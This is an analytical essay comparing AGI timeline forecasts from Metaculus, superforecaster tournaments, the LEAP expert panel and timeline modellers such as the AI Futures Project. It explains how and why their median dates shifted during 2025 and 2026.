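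Samotsvety's milestone also differs from the Metaculus one. 80,000 Hours lists both under the same definition, but Samotsvety used only a demanding Turing test. The AI has to compete against a person who can consult experts and is better at answering knowledge questions than 95% of the population. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the human participants. The team told its members to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter. The test doesn't include robotics, yet Samotsvety's average of 2041 was almost ten years later than the strict Metaculus median a few months afterwards. GPT-4 came out in between, which may explain some of the difference. Some of it probably reflects who was forecasting on Metaculus.

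By the team's own account, its track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Both medians moved later during 2025, but Metaculus's median for the weak question moved by only about as much time as had passed. It was about 22 months away in January 2025, still 22 months away in October 2025, and 24 months away in June 2026.

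On the strict question, the median moved three and a half years later in less than eight months, from April 2030 in February 2025 to October 2033 in October 2025, so the expected wait for AGI grew. Some of this shift happened simply because time passed without AGI. The February forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026. If that probability was spread evenly, about 10 percentage points of it covered the months between the two forecasts. Removing those points and scaling up the rest would move the median about a year and a half later, and probably less, because the years just after 2030 held more probability than the late 2030s. The passage of time therefore doesn't explain at least two years of the shift. 80,000 Hours puts the shift over the year to February 2026 at two years, but judging by the question pages, it was nearly three.

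A general loss of confidence in fast progress, perhaps with added pessimism about robotics, best fits the evidence on why the strict question's date moved later. Newcomers could also have moved it, since the number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to about 1,800 over those eight months, and under the recency weighting 300 new people could easily outweigh everyone else. But a changing crowd can't explain why several individuals in FutureSearch's tracker of named forecasters also moved later in 2025. Pessimism about robots would fit the fact that the forecast on the weak question, which doesn't involve robotics, stayed two years away. It wouldn't explain the changes in the tracker, which follows forecasts of purely cognitive work.

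The forecasts reversed direction in the second half of 2026. Between 20 June and 26 October, the median on the strict question moved 27 months earlier, and the wait on the weak question dropped from 24 months to 10. The number of forecasters on the strict question stayed at 1,900, a rounded figure that could hide dozens of newcomers, but the named forecasters had been moving their dates earlier since the start of the year.

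During this window, on 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The best models had scored under 1% when the benchmark came out in March. Working out an unfamiliar game by playing it is close to what the Atari condition requires, so the result gave users of the weak question a specific reason to change their forecasts. The strict median also moved, although the result is much weaker evidence about whether a model can assemble a model car.

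By early December the strict median had moved another seven months earlier. Users had listed the AI Futures Project's 10 November forecast among the factors on Metaculus' question page. Since Metaculus users read the timeline modellers' work, agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same date independently.

Metaculus's forecasts also imply quite different dates for superintelligence, depending on which questions a reader uses. A superintelligent AI should be able to meet the strict AGI conditions, so it shouldn't arrive before the first system that does. On 26 October the strict median was 38 months later than the weak one, but forecasters on a related Metaculus question expected superintelligence only 28 months after weak AGI. A commenter had pointed out the same kind of conflict in 2023. Part of the conflict may be harmless, since only 357 people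 had answered the superintelligence question and the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.

### One Atari game

In June 2026, the median forecast for weak AGI was June 2028, no earlier than it had been a month before ChatGPT's release. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a similar observation in March 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). Almost everyone believes AI advanced over those four years, so the forecast had probably come to depend on when AI would meet the question's *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement.

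*Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd challenge by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. Only the Atari game was left. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about OpenAI's computer-using agent, argues that the question seems "resolved in spirit", though the agent had trouble with spatial relationships in games.

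Mollick's count is a little generous, because a single system has to meet the conditions and these were three separate systems. A newer model could probably pass all three tests, but the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is hard to verify for any model trained on a large part of the internet. It is also unclear who would settle the question. A company gains little from having its system play a 1984 game for 100 hours, so the question could stay open for some time after a capable system exists.

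This explains the steady two-year wait better than any view about AI progress does. Users who think the game could be beaten whenever somebody makes a serious attempt, but see no sign of one, have reason to keep saying "in a couple of years". This doesn't explain why the strict question's forecast changed direction in 2025 and 2026, because that question doesn't include an Atari game.

By October 2026 some users seem to have thought the condition had already been met. The community gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which was already more than a month in the past. A few of those forecasts may be old ones that nobody updated, but old forecasts carry little weight. The rest make sense only if the users who made them expect a ruling that some existing system qualified.

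## Superforecasters and expert panels: large changes in outlook, late AGI dates

On 31 October 2022, a group of superforecasters finished four months of debate with a median AGI date of 2060. The strict Metaculus median, on nearly the same question, was then about 2040. By spring 2026, superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, with a median date of 2047 if it does. That is a large change, but 2047 is still much later than the date given by an executive who predicts AGI in 2030.

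### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters of 2022 took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest worked on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or long-run risks in general. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts as they worked with teammates.

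The institute couldn't reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will conclude. It also gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants therefore had a reason to think hard, but also to stay close to the consensus.

One question avoided defining AGI and asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that it exists.

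| Median chance that Bostrom affirms AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures takes the superforecasters to 50% in about 2077, and all experts in about 2056.

The superforecasters and experts also forecast when a single system would pass four tests. Three came from the strict Metaculus question, and the fourth, the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, replaced the robotics test. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters' date was twenty years later than Metaculus's, even though Hadshar considers these tests easier than the strict Metaculus ones.

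Debate narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for the four-test system by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused the growth. Superforecasters and experts still disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

In the teams' written reasons, forecasters who expected AGI sooner cited the language models of the time, the chance that larger models would keep improving, and a possible arms race. Those who expected it later thought that scaling would run out of training data or need new breakthroughs, that the last stretch would be the hardest, and that AI generalises poorly, though someone replied that Gato generalised impressively. They also listed events that could interrupt the work, including war, recession, deliberate slowdowns and a catastrophe from another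 cause. At least one team considered that we might live in a simulation where nobody can build AGI. Some forecasters distrusted the exercise because earlier AI forecasts had been so poor and they thought Metaculus leaned optimistic on AI.

Several of the technical reasons for a late date were predictions that the methods of 2022 would stall. Todd judges that the main drivers of progress, including larger training runs and reinforcement learning, were all still working in October 2026. The reasons involving wars and slowdowns are no stronger or weaker than before.

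The superforecasters' dates also depended heavily on the question. After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, now defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a transformation as profound as such AI would bring. The median superforecaster said 13%. Linear interpolation of the same respondents' earlier answers to the Bostrom question gives about 43% by 2070. The new definition is stricter, and participants had no rewards or teammates this time, but a threefold difference is still hard to defend. The same survey produced a 3.8% chance of a year with more than 15% world economic growth by 2070, but a 3% chance by 2100. These two figures are inconsistent, because any such year before 2070 also falls before 2100.

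### How LEAP recruits and polls

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), follows the same people over time, which AI Impacts' surveys mostly don't. It began in June 2025, asks a new set of questions roughly once a month, and should run through 2028.

LEAP recruits experts for their standing in their fields, so they aren't a random sample. In late 2025 it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every wave. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

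Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel isn't wholly independent of the companies, but this seems to make little difference to the forecasts. In the first three waves, the institute compared the professions on every question where one answer clearly meant faster progress. It found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance would produce about 20. Economists weren't noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the industry weren't noticeably more excited.

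However, individual experts disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A LEAP median may therefore not be close to most panelists' own forecasts.

### 2050, or 2057

LEAP asked about AGI in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The milestone is a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against people's performance in 2025, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the institute's summary describes a different milestone, a system that beats the top human performance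 on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version sets a higher standard for each task but doesn't require the system to meet it in every occupation. The 2050 date applies to the first definition, which the summary sets out in full.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. They then gave a date, assuming this happens. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

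Like Mara's 2038, these dates are conditional on AGI arriving. The conditional probabilities must be reduced by a fifth before they can be compared with a forecast that allows for AGI never arriving.

| By | Experts, if AGI arrives this century | Experts, allowing for a 20% chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

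The unconditional median is the year when the right-hand column reaches 50%. Since 80% of 62.5% is 50%, the conditional forecast must reach 62.5% by that year. This is halfway between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line puts the median in 2057 or 2058. The true figure may be slightly earlier, because such forecasts usually put more probability on the years just after the median than on later ones. If the superforecasters' forecast has the same shape, their unconditional median is about 2054.

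Multiplying group medians can give the wrong result. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 100%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 30%, 90% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' unconditional chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 30%. Multiplying medians works well if the people most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That is plausible, so 2057 is probably a decent estimate, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

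The experts' date is about 27 years later than an executive's date of 2030. The gap falls to about 20 years if a journalist quotes the experts' conditional date without the condition.

Superforecasters and experts were far apart in 2022 but gave almost the same AGI date in 2026, and the superforecasters seem to have changed their forecasts much more. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and experts gave 45.5%. In LEAP, both groups' medians imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The two surveys used different milestones and different experts, so these figures don't show that expert opinion stood still. Only a dozen or so experts answered the XPT's Bostrom question, and about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with an unusual interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

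### What moved between Wave 1 and Wave 8

The panel hadn't answered the same AGI question before Wave 8, so we can't tell whether its AGI date moved. But its expectations of AI's importance did change. In both Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, and Wave 8, LEAP asked panelists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (technology of the century), and agriculture is at level 9 (technology of the millennium). Level 10 is for something like the rise of humans.

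Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 points for experts (from 7.86 to 8.06) and by 0.39 points for superforecasters (from 7.50 to 7.89). The public's average rose by only 0.07 points.

These are small steps on a scale whose levels are very far apart. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. The change was clearer in which level participants thought most likely. The superforecasters' most common choice was "technology of the decade" in Wave 1 (38%) and "technology of the century" by Wave 8 (43%). Among experts, the share who thought level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

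Experts' forecasts for the top of the scale changed less, from a combined 32% or so for levels 9 and 10 in Wave 1 to 35% in Wave 8. So the main change is that people who had expected AI to matter as much as the internet now expect it to matter as much as electricity. Someone can make that change without bringing their AGI date forward, because AI could transform the economy while still falling short of the best professionals in some occupations.

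LEAP also asks panelists to explain their forecasts, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on Wave 4, describes panelists who agree on the direction of AI's effects for incompatible reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to let companies raise their revenue dramatically without hiring. If the first group is right, investment could collapse and AI progress could slow, so the panelists' forecasts may stop agreeing as evidence arrives over the next few years.

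### The dispute over "rapid progress"

Wave 1 of LEAP described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The white paper by Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. That figure, which had looked like the LEAP result most relevant to the executives' dates, turned out to measure something else.

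But LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a December 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, pointed out that the answers are therefore forecasts of a vote share. Suppose a panelist thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if it isn't. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, her best forecast of the vote share is 36%. If she answers 23%, she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

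Nobody knows how many panelists reasoned this way. The scenarios took up three and a half pages and didn't repeat the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted giving a plain probability by mistake. titotal suspects that many others did the same. The 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions and is of little use for comparison with an executive's date.

The institute corrected the wording in the paper. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended the design, saying that a future vote can be scored, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Karger also argued that several pieces of evidence supported each of the white paper's five main findings, and titotal agreed that the error didn't overturn them. titotal would have asked for a direct probability and added a question that can be scored.

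A commenter on titotal's post also objected that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, while Metaculus forecasters at the time didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option, and such a demanding "slow" scenario may have shifted all the panelists' sense of what was normal.

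The AGI question in Wave 8 has less of this problem, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. Answers still depend on what forecasters believe about the panel as well as about AI. A forecaster who expects the panelists to argue for years over whether AGI has arrived should give a later date than the one they expect for the technology itself.

Good Judgment made a similar complaint about Wave 5 in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It objected that the institute's blog post made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI overtaking them at forecasting, when the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in whether AI overtakes them. Still, this is a second case in which LEAP's short summary and its full results gave different impressions.

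### A harder question or a real disagreement

Murphy and colleagues conclude that most LEAP forecasts "fall far short" of what AI company leaders have said about imminent superintelligence. Part of the gap arises because the panel answered a harder question. LEAP's AGI must outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation that takes AI longest to master. AI Impacts' respondents also gave a much later date when asked about every occupation than when asked about every task.

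The system must also be on sale. If a company built AGI and kept it for its own staff, the system wouldn't meet LEAP's criteria, though the chief executive might well announce that AGI had arrived. Panelists take the possibility of limited releases seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Some of those who expected this early cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI was already dangerous enough to prompt such restrictions.

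LEAP's milestone is lenient in other ways, since it doesn't require robots and the AI can cost five times as much as a person. The definition also seems unlikely to explain the whole 27-year gap. If it did, panelists would have to believe that the executives' AGI will arrive around 2030 but that AI won't be able to do the remaining occupations until the late 2050s.

A somewhat similar belief does appear in Wave 8. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups thus expect about twenty years between that milestone and AGI. People who think AI will soon automate its own development expect a far shorter gap, and this may be the main reason the panel and the executives disagree.

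Employment forecasts can be compared without agreeing on a definition of AGI. In the first waves, the median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% under the existing trend, so the experts did expect AI to have an effect. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' forecast. Job forecasts also depend on how quickly employers adopt AI, so they only partly reflect beliefs about the technology itself.

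The panel is cautious about consequences even when asked to assume fast progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in Wave 10, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid by 2030, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Growth of 5% would be a huge change from the past two decades' average of about 2% a year, but it is modest for a world that has had AI as good as the best humans for twenty years.

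The panelists reject the executives' outlook for the next few years, but the 27-year gap probably overstates how much the two groups disagree about the technology itself. The clearest test would be to ask the same panel to forecast both an executive's milestone and LEAP's own.

Such a test would need new forecasts. Waves 9 and 10, which ran from May to July 2026, produced no new AGI date, and AI has since done things the panel expected much later. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated the progress of the past 18 months more than experts did, although Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate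 overall on the XPT's questions. A panelist who revised their forecast based on the mathematics alone might now give a date earlier than 2050, while one who thinks the hard part is doing every office job well might barely change theirs.

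## Timeline modellers: later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

Tracking forecasters who publish and revise dates under their own names avoids a problem with group medians, which can move because different people answer. FutureSearch has charted thirteen such forecasters, along with its own forecasts and those of Metaculus. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though Tamay Besiroglu did not. Most of those who revised during 2025 then moved later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Only Benjamin Todd moved earlier that year. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

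FutureSearch loosely applied a common milestone, the automation of most purely cognitive labor. It also rounded the forecasts to four points in time, so some revisions from January 2026 appear under late 2025. The chart is therefore poor for comparing different people's dates, but better for seeing which way each person's date moved, as long as that person kept roughly the same definition.

But these forecasters also read and talk to each other. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, and to the end of 2029 that August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. All four are on the chart, so it shows far fewer than fifteen independent opinions.

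### Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra

The AI Futures Project has also published its two main forecasters' AGI medians since 2018. AGI here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row subtracts a year and a half because both forecasters shortened their timelines by that much in April 2026.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
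|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid 2029 | about mid 2033 |

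Kokotajlo's first two entries are rough guesses based on the probabilities he gave for 2040, and his November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Still, his forecast changed most in 2020, well before ChatGPT, and his median has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since. He joined OpenAI in 2022, so he was not an independent forecaster for part of this period.

Lifland's median fell by 28 years between 2021 and the end of 2024. In 2021 he discounted forecasts of early AGI because he thought people who go into AI lean toward them. By July 2022 he had concluded that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2038, but suspects the reasons were GPT-4 and a revision by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He attributes the next move, to 2035, at least partly to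 spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner. Other forecasters are probably influenced by the people around them too.

Cotra's forecasts start with a 2020 report that estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain. Cotra counted expected improvements in algorithms as extra computing power, then estimated when developers would have enough in total. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the report's median date as 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Lifland's account shows that Cotra later revised the forecast, but Cotra did not move it to an earlier date in 2025. Todd was the only person on the FutureSearch chart who did so that year. In 2026 Cotra published an essay about having underestimated AI again.

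Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a later model in the same family, added the effect of AI automating its own development and originally gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. The AI Futures Project reports that the same model, with updated figures, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This is fairly clean evidence that faster progress brought the dates forward, because the method stayed the same.

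### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate benchmarks, and its model has three stages. AI first takes over coding at a leading AI company, then takes over choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves itself without human researchers. In footnotes to its post, the project defines the milestones by imagining each AI arriving in the present day.

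| Milestone | In short | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders, it keeps the company as fast as human coders without AI would |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human ones without AI | Is also an AC and, using 1% of the computing power, chooses experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the best one |
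| TED-AI | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |

An AC date is therefore not an AGI date. In the winter of 2025–26, Kokotajlo expected AGI about a year after AC, and Lifland two and a half years after. The LEAP panel's medians put AGI about twenty years after AI can reliably do eight-hour software tasks. That milestone is much less demanding than AC, but the panel's forecast of what follows is still very different from Kokotajlo's and Lifland's.

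The calculation for AC extrapolates the measured 80% time horizon, using an assumed doubling time, to the date when it reaches the required length. Suppose the horizon was one hour at the start of 2026, which is about right for Claude Opus 4.5. Kokotajlo's inputs that winter were a doubling time of 5.5 months and a required horizon of three years, or about 6,000 working hours. Getting from one hour to 6,000 takes log₂ 6,000 ≈ 12.6 doublings. At 5.5 months each, that is 69 months, so the AC would arrive in October 2031.

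Kokotajlo's actual median was late 2029, largely because his version of the model makes each doubling easier than the last. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

months. With r = 0.9, a value chosen only for illustration, the 12.6 doublings take 40 months instead of 69, and the AC arrives in May 2029. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 55 months.

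The argument for such *superexponential* growth is that AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length. If a horizon of X means that a company is better off hiring a person for tasks much longer than X, an AI that can do this has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. This is a decent argument that the trend must bend upward at some point, but it doesn't show when. METR found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, one kind of superexponential curve.

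The choice of curve can move the forecast date by many years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo reported that using a pure exponential, with his other inputs unchanged, moved his AC date to 2034. Thomas Kwa found in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing the one parameter that controls this curve could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that parameter well.

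The required horizon is also a guess. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month might be enough or whether it would need to be a hundred years. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and in the spring of 2026 it described its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The model therefore has to extrapolate from measurements in hours to a horizon that could be years long.

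The model then adjusts the trend for growth in computing power and staff, which will probably slow, and for AI speeding up its own research. Kwa's simpler version shows how that feedback works. Software efficiency S grows at the rate

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

where L is human labor, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much more labor and computing power help, and a higher β means that further improvements get harder faster. When AI can do half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, so their labor counts double. At 99% it counts a hundredfold. But α is only about 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's range, and 100^0.2 is about 2.5. So automating 99% of the work makes software progress only two and a half times faster by itself, because researchers still need computing power for their experiments.

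Kwa's version has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It doesn't use time horizons, and it reaches 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. The agreement between the two models is somewhat reassuring about the superexponential curve, which Kwa leaves out, but it isn't independent confirmation because Kwa took many of the parameter values from other timeline models and from asking around. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

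After AC, the main question is how fast AI gets better at choosing experiments, a skill the project calls *research taste*. With Lifland's inputs, 38% of the simulations produce a feedback loop in which better taste alone makes each round of improvement faster than the last. In the median simulation there is no such loop, and progress toward superintelligence also needs more computing power. The AI Futures Project says it trusts this part of the model less than the AC date, and it converts research ability into ability at other jobs only very roughly.

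### Why dates moved later in 2025

Most of these forecasters moved their dates later in 2025, even though AI improved faster that year than its historical average. Ryan Greenblatt explains one reason in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year, Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, might produce a jump, and that a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August was possible. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours.

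The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. That was still too slow for the scenarios with very early AGI. Greenblatt cut his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, partly because another year of steady progress made the long-run trend more trustworthy.

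Greenblatt expected the 80% horizon to double about every 170 days from then on, reaching one month in four years. He expected automating research engineering to take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research another three to eighteen months. Together, these estimates put the automation of all AI research between late 2031 and the spring of 2033. Kokotajlo's date was earlier mainly because he gave a 35% chance that superexponential growth would at least double the pace before the one-month mark, while Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%.

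A reader of the post objected that GPT-5 was weak evidence about the frontier, since OpenAI may have designed it to be cheap to run. The objection seems fair, but Greenblatt also relied on several other large training runs that had produced no jump in capability.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later because its old model contained mistakes. With Lifland's median inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than AC. The December 2025 model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller boost from early AI automation. The old model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and the need for computing power in experiments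 added another. New parameter estimates added the last year, only part of which came from new data about AI.

Lifland had expected the model to have flaws, so in April 2025 his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's estimate. His AGI date therefore moved less than the model's coding date did, by four years, from 2031 to 2035. The project's dates moved later mostly for reasons other than a slowdown in AI.

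### The April 2026 revision

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. The December post had put Lifland's median at mid 2032, which would make his move two years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists two main changes to the inputs. Both forecasters shortened their doubling times, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

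The table applies Kokotajlo's changes to the earlier example, again starting from one hour at the beginning of 2026.

| First doubling | Required horizon | AC if every doubling takes equally long | AC if each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | October 2031 | May 2029 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | January 2031 | February 2029 |
| 4 months | 3 years | March 2030 | June 2028 |
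| 4 months | 1 year | August 2029 | April 2028 |

Together, the two changes bring the date forward by 25 months on the plain exponential and 13 months on the accelerating curve. Most of this comes from the shorter doubling time. With a 4-month doubling time, cutting the required horizon by two thirds brings the date forward by six months on the exponential and only two on the accelerating curve, where the last doublings are quick anyway. It is fortunate that the horizon cut has the smaller effect, because being impressed by a model is a weak reason for such a large cut. Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's even though he kept his required horizon the same.

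The doubling time rests on better evidence, but part of the change came from the project's switch to METR's revised set of tasks, which gives a shorter doubling time. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one early version of GPT-4 by 57%, which makes the trend steeper even without any new models. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

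Still, new models from three companies had kept to the fast trend. Eight months earlier, Greenblatt had calculated that the 80% horizon would have to double every 96 days to reach one month by the start of 2028. He gave that only a 25% chance, but by early 2026 such a pace looked ordinary.

There was a reasonable case for waiting. In December Kokotajlo had attributed the faster trend to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a pace they couldn't sustain once reinforcement learning took up most of their computing power. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) made the same argument and expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's figure of about 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet.

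Kokotajlo had also written in December that he had private information favoring earlier dates and expected his next revision to reflect that. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. If they expect to move their dates earlier next month, they already have a reason to do it today. Some of the April shift was therefore probably overdue rather than a response to the first three months of 2026.

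By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about mid-2029, so there was no longer a gap between him and an executive who named 2030. Lifland's gap with that executive was about three years.

### The August revision: coding speed-up and revenue

By August the project's forecasters were dissatisfied with time horizons, for much the same reasons as Kwa. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways to estimate the AC date. Their favorite is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

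Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to know, but it has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4. If the true figure were 1.2, the date would be only a year later, in May 2029. Increasing the doubling time from five months to ten would move the date to early 2030.

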